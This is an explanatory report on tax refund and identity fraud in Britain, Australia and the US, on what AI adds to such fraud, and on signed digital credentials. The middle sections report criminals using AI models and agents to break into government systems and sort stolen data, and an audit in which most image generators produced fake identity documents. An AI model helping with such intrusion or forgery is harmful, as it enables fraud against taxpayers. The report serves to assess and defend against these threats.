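On 4 June 2025, while HMRC's leaders were giving evidence to Parliament's Treasury Committee, its chair, Meg Hillier, learned from the news that HMRC had locked a number of taxpayers' online accounts. According to the transcript in Beyond the Vote's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2025), the officials explained that criminals had used personal data to get into existing accounts or create new ones, and had then claimed repayments. HMRC was writing to about 100,000 people, or 0.2 per cent of those who pay tax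 through PAYE, the system in which employers deduct tax from wages.

The officials put the loss at £47 million. Six days later, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, corrected this to £49 million in a letter, which Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Chair from the First Permanent Secretary* (2025) summarises. He repeated the new figure to the Public Accounts Committee in *Collecting the right tax from wealthy individuals* (2025). Across 100,000 accounts, that is an average of £490 each, an unremarkable sum for a tax repayment. The state bore the loss, and Marks said no customer would lose money.

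Hillier was puzzled because she found it hard to get into her own account, and two-factor authentication was supposed to prevent this. Angela MacDonald, HMRC's deputy chief executive, replied that a person with no digital account can set one up. Many victims had never needed one because their employer handled their tax. Two-factor authentication ties an account to whoever opened it, so a criminal who opens one in a victim's name controls the second factor.

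Opening an account required some evidence of identity. According to ACCA's *HMRC repayment fraud* (2025), a notice from an accountancy body, HMRC wrote in its letters that the criminals may have used a name, a date of birth, and an address or National Insurance number, and possibly data from a passport, driving licence or credit file. HMRC told victims that it did not know where the criminals had obtained each victim's details. Marks later attributed the data in general terms to phishing, leaks from other organisations and the dark web, as quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HM Revenue and Customs on security and customer service* (2025).

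HMRC said this was not a cyber-attack, because nobody had broken into its systems or extracted data from them. Hillier answered that most people would call it one. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because stronger defences against intruders would not have stopped people who used the normal registration process and gave the right answers.

The committee was also annoyed that it heard so late about a fraud HMRC had been investigating since the previous year. Part of MacDonald's explanation was that HMRC had to make sure it was talking to the real customer and not the criminal. Once an impostor has enrolled as Ana, the account may list the impostor's contact details, and a warning sent to them would reach the impostor instead of Ana.

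### False myGov accounts in Australia

Australians reach many government services through a single website, myGov. They create an account and link it to their records at the Australian Taxation Office (ATO), Medicare (the public health insurer) or Centrelink (which pays benefits). In what officials call unauthorised linking, a fraudster creates a new myGov account and links it to someone else's record. If the victim already has a myGov account, it continues to work normally.

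In late 2022 a large volume of stolen personal information went on sale online, and reports suggested that fraudsters were using it to link false accounts to ATO records and claim refunds, according to Government News' *Services Australia taken to task over myGov security*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, investigated after receiving complaints and published the results in *Keeping myGov secure*.

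Anderson found that the security measures focused on keeping fraudsters out of genuine myGov accounts, which does not protect against false ones. Information Age's *Security holes found in myGov fraud protections* explains that the main barrier to linking a record to an account was proof that the person owned the record, and that the standard of proof differed between agencies. It called the controls "not adequate". SBS, the public broadcaster, reports that many victims had their accounts locked and their payments suspended in response to the fraud, a serious problem for someone living on a Centrelink benefit.

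A second watchdog, the Inspector-General of Taxation and Taxation Ombudsman (IGTO), examined what fraudsters did after they got in. Over half of the submissions it received described cases such as somebody changing the bank details on a taxpayer's ATO account without permission, according to the IGTO's announcement of its findings. Other submissions described fraudsters registering taxpayers for business numbers or for GST, the Australian equivalent of VAT, and then lodging statements that generated refunds, as Brownlee reports in *ATO’s systems vulnerable to tax fraud, IGTO report cautions*. The submissions came from people with a complaint, so the share is weak evidence about tax fraud in general.

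The IGTO subtitled its interim report, *Tax Identity Fraud* (2024), "The importance of bank account integrity". Bank accounts are a sensible place to look for a defence, because a fraudster who knows everything about Ana still needs the refund paid into an account other than hers. A tax agency can compare the name on the receiving account with the taxpayer's name, or delay payment after a change of details. These measures work even if the whole tax registry has leaked, but they would be less effective against an impostor who had already opened a bank account in Ana's name. The report made 13 recommendations, and the ATO (2024) agreed in principle with most of them.

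### The Identity Protection PIN

The IRS has a defence that works at an earlier point, when a return arrives. The Identity Protection PIN, or IP PIN, is a six-digit number that a taxpayer must include on a federal tax return. The IRS first gave it to victims of identity theft and later opened it to anyone with a Social Security number or the equivalent number for other taxpayers. It works as follows:

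1. The taxpayer asks for a PIN and proves their identity, normally online through ID.me.
2. The IRS gives them a number that only the two of them should know.
3. The taxpayer puts the number on their return or passes it to their tax preparer, who cannot request one on a client's behalf.
4. When a return arrives under that Social Security number, the IRS looks for the PIN. It rejects an electronic return that lacks the right one and examines a paper return more closely.
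5. The PIN expires at the end of the calendar year, and the IRS generates another.

These rules appear in several pieces of guidance, including a July tax tip from the IRS (2026) and *Identity Protection PIN Opt-In Program for Taxpayers* (2026). According to IRS guidance, the Identity Protection PIN applies to any return filed during the year, so a thief can't avoid it by filing a late return for an earlier year.

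Unlike a Social Security number, an Identity Protection PIN isn't used to look up a person's records, so the IRS can change it every year without causing confusion, and employers and credit bureaus don't need a copy. Data leaked from a registry in 2015 therefore doesn't help a thief guess a PIN issued in 2026.

A thief who had the details of all 113,383 people whose transcripts leaked, and made one random guess at each person's six-digit PIN, would have only about a one-in-nine chance of getting even one right. PINs leaked from a tax preparer's files would work only until the end of the year.

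An Identity Protection PIN works only if the IRS gives it to the right person, every year and again whenever someone loses it. In March 2016 the agency suspended its online tool for retrieving lost PINs because thieves had been using it. The tool had relied on the same sort of identity questions as Get Transcript.

Honest people lose their PINs too, and the IRS then rejects their electronic returns until they recover the number. Recovery is slower for those who can't pass the online identity check. In 2024, individuals with incomes below $79,000 and couples with incomes below $158,000 could send in a form and wait for the IRS to call (IRS, 2024). People with higher incomes could go to an IRS office.

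Confirmed victims of identity theft automatically receive a new PIN each year and, under the 2024 rules, could not opt out. This protects people whose data criminals already have, but it also leaves them with a permanent chore because of someone else's crime. The IRS mails the PINs but doesn't have a current address for everyone. After the Get Transcript breach, it sent no warning letter to victims whose address it could not establish.

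TIGTA found that the IRS had not offered a PIN to 79,122 people whose Get Transcript accounts thieves had tried and failed to open. The IRS rejected TIGTA's recommendation to issue them PINs, although it admitted that its policy might be inconsistent. TIGTA had the better argument, because even a failed attempt suggested that a criminal already had the person's Social Security number.

Uptake is harder to establish than the rules, but the number of returns the IRS still stops for other reasons is one sign that it remains limited. The IRS held nearly three million returns as suspected identity theft in fiscal year 2025, according to Redact, a privacy software company that credits the figure to the National Taxpayer Advocate, the IRS's internal watchdog.

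The IRS could make the PIN compulsory. Americans file roughly 160 million individual returns a year. If 2 per cent of filers lost their PIN, about 3.2 million people would need help, slightly more than now have a return held on suspicion of identity theft. The 2 per cent is a guess, but at any similar rate a universal PIN would shift much of the work from fraud investigators to telephone staff. It would still stop many false refunds, and an honest taxpayer who has lost a PIN is easier to help than one whose refund has gone to a stranger.

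### Fraud that did not need AI

The Get Transcript thieves were active in 2014 and 2015, years before chatbots could write convincing letters or working code. Even so, TIGTA found 28 e-mail addresses that had each been used to target more than 1,000 taxpayers' accounts. The Australian press was already reporting a growing problem with false myGov accounts in 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year.

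It is less clear whether AI played a part in the British case, because it came later. Marks and MacDonald did not mention AI when they explained the case to the Treasury Committee. Criminals could have used AI to write the phishing messages that collected some of the data, but older methods are enough to explain the fraud. Phishing for tax data continues. HMRC received 48,119 reports of fraudsters impersonating it in the year to October 2026, according to 4ni's *HMRC Warns Of Self Assessment Scams* (2026), and one scam that August sent people to a fake government page to claim a refund.

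The best evidence of AI use in a tax case comes from Mexico, where an operator used AI to steal taxpayers' records. No published account describes a false refund resulting from the theft.

Comparing the years before and after AI tools became common would be a better test than individual cases, but Britain lacks the figures to do this. In April 2026 a member of parliament asked how many HMRC online accounts had been compromised in each of the last three financial years. According to Parallel Parliament's *Revenue and Customs* (2026), the minister, Dan Tomlinson, replied that HMRC could not provide a full breakdown because different teams record the cases in different systems.

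## What AI adds to identity fraud

Large frauds with stolen identities are older than today's AI tools, so finding AI in a recent case doesn't show that the fraud depended on it. AI adds more when the offender's own time and skill were limiting the fraud. Someone who needs an hour for each victim can attack about 2,000 people in a working year, and software that cuts the hour to a minute raises that to about 120,000. Working faster helps much less if the main difficulty was getting the victims' data or finding a bank account to receive the money.

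AI could make it easier to break into systems, sort the stolen data, produce images of documents, and imitate a person in a call or a face check. Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell defences, and it is strongest for intrusion.

### Breaking into systems

Intrusion used to require skills that most criminals lacked. If Claude did three quarters of the remote activity in the Mexican case, as Gambit estimates, and every part took equal effort, the operator did about four times as much as they could have done alone. This modest multiple understates the change for an unskilled person, who would have achieved almost nothing alone. The presumed Danish hacker claimed to be unskilled.

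In *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026), written for the Institute for Security Studies, a South African think tank, Karen Allen describes a second case, in which hackers used AI agents against a government technology authority in North Africa. The intrusion exposed more than 300,000 national identity records and data on more than 500,000 companies. Allen's article summarises Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the AI company's account of how people had misused Claude, and is therefore not independent of it. Neither publication names the country, so outsiders cannot ask the authority to confirm the loss.

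The number is small for a national registry, since even Libya, the least populous country usually counted as North African, has about seven million people. The records may therefore cover only people with accounts at the authority. Anthropic links the operator to Russian state espionage and found that it had more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. A spy service already has trained staff, so it was less limited by labour than the person in Mexico was. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone used the identity records for fraud.

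Anthropic claims more broadly that lone offenders now sustain campaigns against many victims, work that would have needed several skilled people a year earlier. The company chose its most notable cases, and it sees only how people use its own product. In those cases, humans still picked the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken. Justin Hornsby, chief information officer of Alpha Group, similarly told the Institute for Security Studies that "we are not seeing fully automated attacks quite yet".

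*Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports research by the security company Dream on AI agents that compromised 85 accounts at an Asian government and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream describes the agents as autonomous. Such attacks are also getting cheaper. *This is what an AI-run hacking spree looks like* (TechCentral, 2026) reports that AI agents broke into the websites of more than 100 companies for about $5,000 in usage fees, or less than $50 a company. At that price, an offender can afford to attack organisations that would not have justified a week of a skilled person's time, such as the small firms with access to the Danish register.

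However, ordinary measures would have stopped much of this. The North African intruder got in with stolen login details, which are much less useful where staff also need a second authenticator. SOCRadar credits good maintenance with protecting the Monterrey water utility. Such maintenance is mostly patching, the routine installation of fixes that software makers publish. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), a summary of complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, recommends second authenticators, the removal of default passwords, and accounts that give each employee access only to what they need. This advice concerns ransomware, but the same measures protect a registry.

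AI makes slow maintenance more dangerous. Anthropic describes one breach of a software company that took only hours from first access to bulk theft, and an office that installs fixes once a month is slow by that standard. Separating networks reduces this danger, because working faster doesn't help an intruder who can't reach the registry from the machine they have taken over. But somebody has to build and maintain the separation, and public bodies that were short of technical staff before AI still are.

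### Sorting stolen data

AI adds very little to a thief's ability to search a copied registry or link it to other data. The registry is already organized, so any ordinary database program can search it. If the thief has a second file containing the same identity numbers, the program can join the two in seconds.

Somebody has to read stolen mailboxes, scanned letters and the contents of unfamiliar servers. An OpenAI model produced 2,597 server reports in the Mexican campaign, which lasted about seven weeks. If each report had taken an analyst an hour, which is a guess, one analyst would have needed about 65 weeks to write them all, and the operator would have needed about nine full-time analysts to keep up. Nobody has published an assessment of how accurate the reports were.

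Anthropic has reported similar uses. The group that broke into the North African authority used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of data from its victims. A French-speaking criminal combined data from several French breaches into one searchable service, including records of about 400,000 telephone and internet customers with their bank account numbers. An earlier report, Anthropic (2025), describes someone who used AI to analyse stolen login data and build profiles of the victims.

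Profiles are useful to a fraudster because some victims have far more to steal than others. Out of 400,000 people, a few thousand may have large savings or a refund due, and most criminals would not spend the time to find them by hand. Labour probably limited how much fraudsters could use this sort of material. The published cases describe how offenders used AI but include no figures for what they earned from it.

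### Two tests of document images

Images of false identity documents were already fairly cheap. Underground services have sold them for years, and Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, concludes from public samples that these services rely mainly on templates and ordinary image editing, with AI in a minor role. An image generator saves an offender the trouble of finding a seller. Whether the generated image is good enough matters more, and two tests from 2026 seem to give conflicting results.

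*AI Generates Fake IDs* (2026) describes an audit by AI or Not, a company that sells software for detecting AI-made images. The company made 75 requests to 16 commercial image generators and graded each result as high fidelity, low fidelity or refused. The generators produced an identity document of high or low fidelity in 69 cases (92 per cent). The documents covered 17 countries and 16 US states.

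The 92 per cent mostly measures how rarely the generators refused. Only five of the 16 reached the top grade, which AI or Not defined as plausible with no noticeable defects. The other 11 produced wrong fonts, garbled small print or bad proportions. If each generator received about the same number of requests, the best five handled about 23 of the 75, so perhaps a third of all requests produced something convincing. Anatoly Kvitnitsky, AI or Not's chief executive, said the company had expected the major firms to have real safeguards but found them missing or misplaced, according to Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation*.

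Vinogradov, a graduate researcher, asked a range of open and commercial models to generate documents from scratch and then to alter or add to existing pictures of cards. He examined the results as a document examiner would, rather than counting successes. The models reproduced the layout and colours plausibly but failed on fine detail. Tiny lettering became unreadable, security patterns turned smooth, and portraits looked like digital photographs instead of engravings.

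| | AI or Not | Vinogradov |
|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2026 | January 2026 |
| Material | 75 requests to 16 commercial generators | Selected examples from open and commercial models |
| Test | Whether the generator complies and the image looks right | Whether the image has the marks of real printing and materials |
| Result | 69 images of some quality; five generators reached the top grade | Plausible overall appearance; failures in texture, small print and security features |
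| Not tested | Chips, check digits, issuer records, live-person tests | Success rates; real verification systems |
| Interest | Sells a detector that it credits with finding every image | Academic work, independent of any employer |

Both can be right because AI or Not judged appearance and Vinogradov judged structure. A real identity card is printed on paper or plastic and often engraved with a laser, and a good photograph of it records traces of each process. An image generator learns what cards look like from pictures, so it reproduces their general look without these traces. Both tests included image models from the same company. AI or Not gave them its top grade, while Vinogradov found that they degraded the security patterns, which suggests that the choice of test explains much of the disagreement.

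The two authors also agree on more than a reader would guess from their headlines. Vinogradov accepts that most people cannot tell a sophisticated forgery from a real document, and that some verification services still look mainly at general appearance. He warns that blur, compression and poor light remove the fine detail an examiner needs, whether or not the document is genuine. A bank that accepts such pictures is judging appearance, even if its procedures describe the step differently.

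Vinogradov cites September 2025 advice from Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, encouraging financial firms to examine security features such as holograms. A short video of the customer tilting the card reveals more than a still picture. He also recommends high-resolution images and cross-checks against trusted data sources, but a forger with a leaked registry will pass the cross-checks. AI or Not found that users could set every field on the generated documents, so a forger can fill them in with real details from the leak.

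Image models have improved since January, and Vinogradov did not regard their flaws as a permanent barrier. The later tests don't settle whether newer models still have these flaws, because they looked for noticeable defects and not for those that only an expert would find. In June 2026 Abrar, writing for the Bangladeshi research site Dismislab, tested four AI models on the country's national identity card. One of them edited the card crudely, warned repeatedly that using a forged card could break the law, and refused to change the signature. A relying party can't count on such refusals, because they vary from model to model.

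AI or Not's claim to have detected 100 per cent of the images also needs care, because the company tested its own product on images produced for its own audit. A perfect score on 69 images is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 4 per cent, by the usual statistical rule for a test with no failures. The audit also gives no figure for how often the detector wrongly flags genuine photographs. At a bank with 99,000 honest applicants a year, an error rate of 1 per cent would wrongly flag 990 of them.

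### Imitating a person

A person can hold only one telephone conversation at a time, so labour limited telephone fraud more than other fraud work. Software that converses in a natural voice removes that limit, and software that copies a particular person's voice allows impersonations that most fraudsters could never do themselves. Vinogradov describes a 2019 case in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice and obtained $243,000.

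British loss figures do not yet show a surge in this kind of fraud. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banks' trade body, puts 2025 losses to criminals posing as bank staff or police at £55.5 million, the lowest since 2020. Criminals posing as company bosses took £5.6 million, the lowest since 2021. Imitation may still have improved, with losses held down by bank measures that work however convincing the caller sounds. UK Finance points out that banks now compare the name on the receiving account with the name the customer typed, and that warnings appear during the payment.

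Passing a remote face check in someone else's name used to require a lookalike or a physical mask. AI can now animate an ordinary photograph, which makes leaks of face images much more serious. A report by Awudu and colleagues for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, describes a leak in El Salvador in late 2024 that included the identity numbers and facial images of more than 5.1 million people, most of the country's population.

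Their examples of actual frauds deserve more caution. They report that criminals used AI-made videos, AI-generated documents and purchased personal data to create hundreds of fake customers at a Southeast Asian financial start-up in early 2024. They also attribute more than £10 million in fraudulent loans and credit to a similar campaign against a British digital bank. But their source for the regulator's response to that campaign dates from 2020, four years before the article they cite for the fraud itself. They also cite a 2023 publication by an identity-checking firm for a 1,500 per cent rise in Germany between 2022 and 2024. These frauds probably happened in some form, but the figures are poorly supported.

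Awudu and colleagues report that a committee of Nigeria's university admissions board found more than 6,000 cases of altered photographs and blended fingerprints among examination candidates. They do not give separate counts for the two methods, and blending fingerprints does not obviously require AI.

The labour and skill required used to limit face imitation. Demonstrations have shown that software can now imitate a face well enough to pass a weak liveness check, which tests whether a live person is present. Nobody has measured well how often this succeeds against banks.

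### Counting attempts

Most of the dramatic numbers about AI and identity fraud come from firms that sell identity checks. Their data is useful because they see millions of documents and faces that nobody else sees. But they benefit when customers are alarmed, and their percentages are often calculated from quite different totals.

Entrust's *Detecting fraud in the age of AI* (2025) links deepfakes, AI-made imitations of a person, to one in five biometric fraud attempts. A table in Signzy's *How AI-Generated Fake IDs Bypass KYC Document Verification* gives a figure of one in 100 failed identity checks, from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which also sells identity-checking services. The two figures could both be true because they are shares of different totals. For example, if a bank runs 100,000 face checks, 5,000 might fail, mostly because of bad light or old photographs. If 250 of those failures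 are fraud attempts and 50 of the attempts involve a deepfake, deepfakes make up one in five fraud attempts, one in 100 failed checks and one in 2,000 checks overall.

Growth rates also mislead, because a small starting count can produce a very large percentage. Entrust's *Identity in the Age of Deepfakes* (2025), which argues against panic, reports that the company saw its first deepfake attempt in 2021 and a 3,000 per cent increase in 2023. A firm that saw ten attempts one year would reach that rate with 310 the next. Signzy's table also lists AI-driven document fraud up 90 per cent, digital forgeries up 244 per cent and AI-generated identity documents in Europe up 281 per cent, each from a different company with its own customers. Such figures can rise without any increase in fraud, because a firm that doubles its customers will find about twice as many forgeries, and one that improves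 its detector will find forgeries it used to miss.

Counting attempts also exaggerates the number of people involved. Biometric Update's *Generative AI enabling identity fraud at scale* reports that the identity-checking firm Au10tix traced 22,080 account-opening attempts over eight months to a single passport, which criminals had repeatedly altered with AI. The figure counts attempts that Au10tix detected, so it doesn't measure losses.

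AI reduced labour in that case, because nobody would alter one passport 22,080 times by hand. But the repetition also exposed the campaign. An offender who used the details of 22,080 real people once each would leave a less obvious pattern, and a leaked registry would supply those details.

Awudu and colleagues lend academic authority to some of these commercial figures. They state that synthetic identities rose by more than 500 per cent in Britain, a figure from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which counted "high-risk" identities between 2020 and 2023. Much of that period came before chatbots and good image generators were widely available. The firm also assigned the "high-risk" label using its own scoring, so the count includes suspected as well as confirmed frauds.

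Awudu and colleagues also count "deepfake-relevant" weaknesses in a public database of software flaws, and find a rise from 4,208 in 2020 to 10,500 in 2024. About 71 per cent of the 2024 total is a single common type of website flaw that has no special connection with AI or identity. They reason that an attacker could use such a flaw to place a false video on a trusted site, but an attacker could equally use it to place false text there. The number of software flaws of every kind reported each year also roughly doubled over the same period. The paper's advice to test for a live person and use more than one biometric is sensible and does not depend on the count.

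Even accurate figures on false documents cover only part of the problem. Sumsub, another identity-checking firm, says 76 per cent of fraud happens after the customer has joined, according to TechRadar's *Synthetic ID document fraud is exploding worldwide thanks entirely to Generative AI*. Not all sellers' data show fraud rising. TransUnion's *The Impersonation Epidemic Drives Costly Fraud Attacks* (2026) reports that the overall rate of suspected digital fraud fell to 3.8 per cent in 2025, while fraud in opening and taking over accounts grew.

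### Counting losses

The FBI first published separate figures on AI-related complaints for 2025. It received 22,364 of them, about 2 per cent of all complaints. They involved losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion reported in total. Investment scams accounted for about $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, leaving roughly $260 million for all other AI-related complaints. Losses from identity theft, with or without AI, were $185.8 million.

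These complaints "contained references" to AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. Victims often cannot tell whether software produced a letter or a voice, and the FBI accepts that the total may be too low. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) treats the total as a minimum, which is a little too confident because some victims may blame AI for an ordinary lie. Undercounting still seems the more likely error, especially for identity theft, where the victim usually never meets the impostor.

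Interpol's figure for Africa is far higher. The Institute for Security Studies quotes its warning that 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across the continent were "AI-enabled". Interpol is probably using a much wider definition, perhaps including any message that a chatbot helped to write, since African criminals are unlikely to use AI 25 times as often as those who target Americans.

Britain has better loss data, though the figures don't separate out AI. UK Finance counts a case only if somebody lost money. Losses from card identity theft, in which criminals use personal details to open or take over a card account, tripled from £26.3 million in 2021 to £79.1 million in 2023. They then fell for two years while AI tools kept improving, and were £54.0 million in 2025, down 12 per cent on the year before. Part of that total was third-party application fraud, in which criminals open an account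 in somebody else's name. It fell by 17 per cent in 2025 to £16.1 million over 21,141 cases, or about £760 a case. That was little more than 1 per cent of all the payment fraud UK Finance recorded.

The same report shows that attempts can rise much faster than losses. In a foreword, two companies that sell fraud detection cite data from nine British institutions showing a 62 per cent rise in scam attempts. Across UK Finance's members, the number of customers tricked into making a payment rose by 7 per cent and the money they lost by 19 per cent. Banks also stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take without the customer's authorisation. If AI is producing more attempts, the banks' controls are stopping many of them, but the loss figures don't include the cost of those controls.

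The count kept by Cifas, a British fraud prevention service whose members share fraud records, did rise in 2025, by 6 per cent to more than 444,000 cases, according to FinTech Global's *UK fraud hits record high as AI accelerates crime*. About 320,000 of them, or 72 per cent, involved identity fraud or account takeover. Cifas's members include firms outside banking, such as telephone companies, and its cases include frauds that a member stopped. The two sets of figures are therefore compatible with criminals trying more often in more places and taking less from each bank.

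Neither set covers the state's own losses. Criminals obtained £49 million from HMRC through taxpayers' accounts, about three times what banks lost in 2025 to card accounts opened in other people's names. UK Finance's total excludes the HMRC loss because HMRC is not a bank.

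## Documents and credentials signed by the issuer

A signed credential is a set of identity data that carries the issuer's digital signature. AI tools have made it easier to produce a convincing document, and a leaked registry supplies accurate details to put in it, but neither gives a forger the issuer's private key. A relying party can therefore still run a document check on a signed credential after every name and number in the registry has become public.

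### Keys, digests and signatures

An issuer such as a tax authority starts by generating two keys that belong together. It keeps the private key and publishes the public key. Signing and verifying a certificate then takes four steps:

1. The issuer's software turns the data on the certificate into a digest, a number of fixed length, using a public procedure called a hash function. Changing one letter of the address produces a completely different digest.
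2. The software combines the digest with the private key. The result is the signature, which goes on the certificate.
3. A bank that receives the certificate computes the digest again from the data in front of it.
4. The bank combines the signature with the public key and tests whether the result fits its own digest. If it does, somebody with the private key signed exactly these data.

The hash function, the public key, the data and the finished signature can all be public without helping a forger.

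RSA, a method from the 1970s that many issuers still use, works the same way with tiny numbers as with the large ones used in practice. Suppose the tax authority's public key has modulus 33 and exponent 3, and its private key is the exponent 7. Every result is the remainder after division by 33. The certificate of Ana, the invented bank customer, has the digest 4.

The authority signs the digest, 4, by raising it to the power of 7, which gives 16,384. Dividing that by 33 leaves a remainder of 16, which is the signature. To check it, the bank cubes 16, which gives 4,096. Dividing that by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, which matches the digest the bank computed itself, so the signature is valid.

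Suppose a forger makes a certificate for Ben, using his true details from a leaked registry, and copies Ana's signature, 16, onto it. Ben's data have the digest 5. The bank cubes 16, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4 instead of 5, so it rejects the certificate. Ben's certificate would need the signature 14, because 14 cubed is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5. The authority can find 14 by raising 5 to the power of 7 and taking the remainder in the same way, but the forger doesn't know the 7.

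The exponents undo each other because 3 × 7 is 21, and the twenty-first power of any whole number leaves the same remainder on division by 33 as the number itself. Anyone who factors 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private exponent, so this key protects nothing. A 2,048-bit modulus, which matches the length of the signature on an Aadhaar code, has more than 600 digits, and nobody has publicly factored a modulus that large. Real digests are also far longer, so two different certificates practically never share one.

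A thief with a complete copy of a tax registry can fill in every taxpayer's certificate correctly and compute every digest, but can't sign the certificates, because the issuer's private key is not among the taxpayers' records. The operator in the Mexican campaign had live tax data but could not produce a valid seal.

The bank needs the right public key, because if it accepted whatever key came with a forged certificate, the forger's own signature would verify. Issuers deal with this through key certificates, in which an authority the bank already trusts signs a statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular issuer. The signed formats now in use differ mainly in how the verifier gets these keys and in what the issuer signs.

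### The passport chip

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for passports in its standard Doc 9303. According to *Border Security* (2010), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), the chip in an American passport holds the traveller's name, date and place of birth, gender, nationality, passport number, expiry date and face image. It also holds digests of these data, a digital signature and the signer's key certificate.

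The signature covers the list of digests. According to *Cryptographical verification of ePassport data*, a guide from the identity-checking company Veriff, the software first traces the key certificate on the chip back to the issuing country and verifies the signature. It then recomputes the digests from the data it has read and compares them with the signed ones.

Each country runs a signing authority whose master key certifies the keys that sign its passports. These authorities send their key certificates to a directory that ICAO maintains, where other countries can collect them, according to *Understanding Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) in Passport Management* by the Secure Identity Alliance, an industry body. A border post that has loaded the certificates can check a passport's signature without a network connection.

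An impostor can pass a face check by carrying a forged card with her own photograph. The signed face image on a passport chip prevents this, because a different photograph has a different digest and the signature no longer verifies. A match between the traveller's face and the signed image therefore shows that the traveller is the person to whom the state issued the passport. The signature check detects both counterfeit chips and altered genuine ones, so the face comparison only has to detect an impostor carrying someone else's genuine passport.

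### Signed codes on paper

Germany's federal information security agency, BSI, specifies a digital seal for documents without a chip, such as visa stickers. The seal is a two-dimensional barcode containing signed data that an optical reader can verify. BSI (2021) recommends it for visas as comparatively cheap and highly secure. BSI has also defined versions for social insurance cards and residence permits, and ICAO has adopted its encoding, according to BSI's *Technical Guideline TR-03137* (2020). ICAO's Doc 9303 now covers such visible digital seals on visas and emergency travel documents, according to Biometric Update's *Veridos supports ICAO standard update for biometric verification of travel documents*.

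The signed data on a visa include the holder's details and the number of the passport it belongs to. The seal refers to the signer's key certificate, which the verifier must already have, so the check works offline. An ordinary black-and-white barcode has little room for a photograph. This is a bigger problem for a paper certificate presented alone than for a visa, because the visa's passport number identifies a passport with a signed face image. BSI has specified a coloured barcode with more space. Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute, uses it in an app that scans a paper document with a phone and shows whether and where somebody has changed it.

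India's signed code reaches far more people. In 2018 UIDAI introduced a secure, digitally signed QR code, according to its *Aadhaar offline verification handbook*. The signed data are the person's name, address, gender, date of birth, photograph and last four digits of the Aadhaar number, along with a masked mobile number and email address. UIDAI's *Secure QR Code Reader Beta* lists the code on every form of Aadhaar, including the posted letter, the plastic card and the phone app. A hotel clerk, for example, can scan the code with UIDAI's free app, without connecting to UIDAI's database, and compare the photograph on the screen with the guest. The signature is 2,048 bits long, according to UIDAI's *Secure QR Code Reader*.

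Mexico's tax authority, SAT, digitally signs a line of text on the tax status certificate and prints the resulting seal below it as a longer string of characters. A recipient with SAT's key certificate and suitable software could verify the seal offline. Few employers have such software, so in practice they depend on SAT's website.

### Codes that open a web page

A QR code is printed data that a camera can read. Many documents carry a plain one that contains a web address. Anyone can make such a code for any address, and the person who made the document chose where it leads. A clerk who scans it and sees a convincing page with a green tick therefore still doesn't know whether the document is genuine.

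Clerks can tell the two kinds of code apart by what can read them. An ordinary phone camera opens a plain code in the browser. According to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on Aadhaar Secure QR Code* (2025), posted by an Indian university, generic scanners cannot read the Aadhaar code, and users need UIDAI's official app. The app contains UIDAI's public key and uses it to check the signature. The leaflet stresses encryption, but anyone can download the app that reads the data, so the protection against forgery comes from the signature.

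Some plain codes lead to the issuer's real website, where a relying party can check a specific document, as with Chilean certificates and Mexican electronic invoices. Clerks are safer typing the issuer's known address or using a saved bookmark than following a link from the document.

Checking a document on the issuer's site has several advantages over checking a signature. It works for paper documents and needs only a browser. The site can show that the issuer has since cancelled the document, which an earlier signature can't reflect. If the site displays the issuer's own copy, the clerk can compare it with the paper and spot an altered address or income.

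Checking a document on the issuer's site fails when the site or the clerk's connection is down, and it shows the issuer which organisation is asking about whom. If the site asks only for a name and a taxpayer number and confirms that they match, it is doing a record check, which a forger with a leaked registry will pass. The site has to ask for something that appears only on the document, such as a long random code. With sixteen random digits and ten million valid certificates, a single guess has a one in a billion chance of matching one. Sequential serial numbers don't give this protection. A site that displays personal details also needs a limit on queries, as the September breach of Denmark's population register showed.

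### Licences and credentials on a phone

A printed code is the same for everyone who looks at it. A phone can also prove that it is the device to which the issuer gave the credential. This is the usual form of holder binding, the link between a credential and its rightful holder.

One example is the mobile driving licence defined by the international standard ISO/IEC 18013-5. When a driver adds a licence to their phone, the phone creates its own key pair and sends the public key to the licensing authority. The authority signs a package containing that public key and a digest of each detail on the licence. When a police officer's reader connects to the phone over a short-range radio link, the phone signs data unique to that session. The reader checks the authority's signature to confirm that the authority issued the licence, and the phone's signature to confirm that this is the right phone.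 Neither device has to be online if the reader has already loaded the licensing authorities' key certificates.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, publishes a more general format called Verifiable Credentials. An issuer makes claims about a subject, for instance that Ana has a degree, and attaches a proof, usually a signature. The standard does not require a particular signature method. The credential includes an identifier for its issuer, often a web address, which the verifier uses to find the issuer's public key. This is convenient for a university that belongs to no international directory, but the verifier must decide for itself whether the address is really the university's.

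SD-JWT (selective disclosure JWT) comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, another standards body. A JWT is a small signed packet of data that many websites use for logins.

| Format | What the issuer signs | Where the verifier gets the public key | Network during the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport chip | Digests of the personal details and face image | Countries' key certificates, many of them in ICAO's directory | No |
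| Visible digital seal | Details of the visa or other document | Key certificates that the issuer publishes | No |
| Aadhaar secure QR code | Personal details, photograph, last four digits of the number | UIDAI's reader app | No |
| Mexican tax certificate | A line of text on the certificate | SAT's key certificate | Only if the recipient uses SAT's website |
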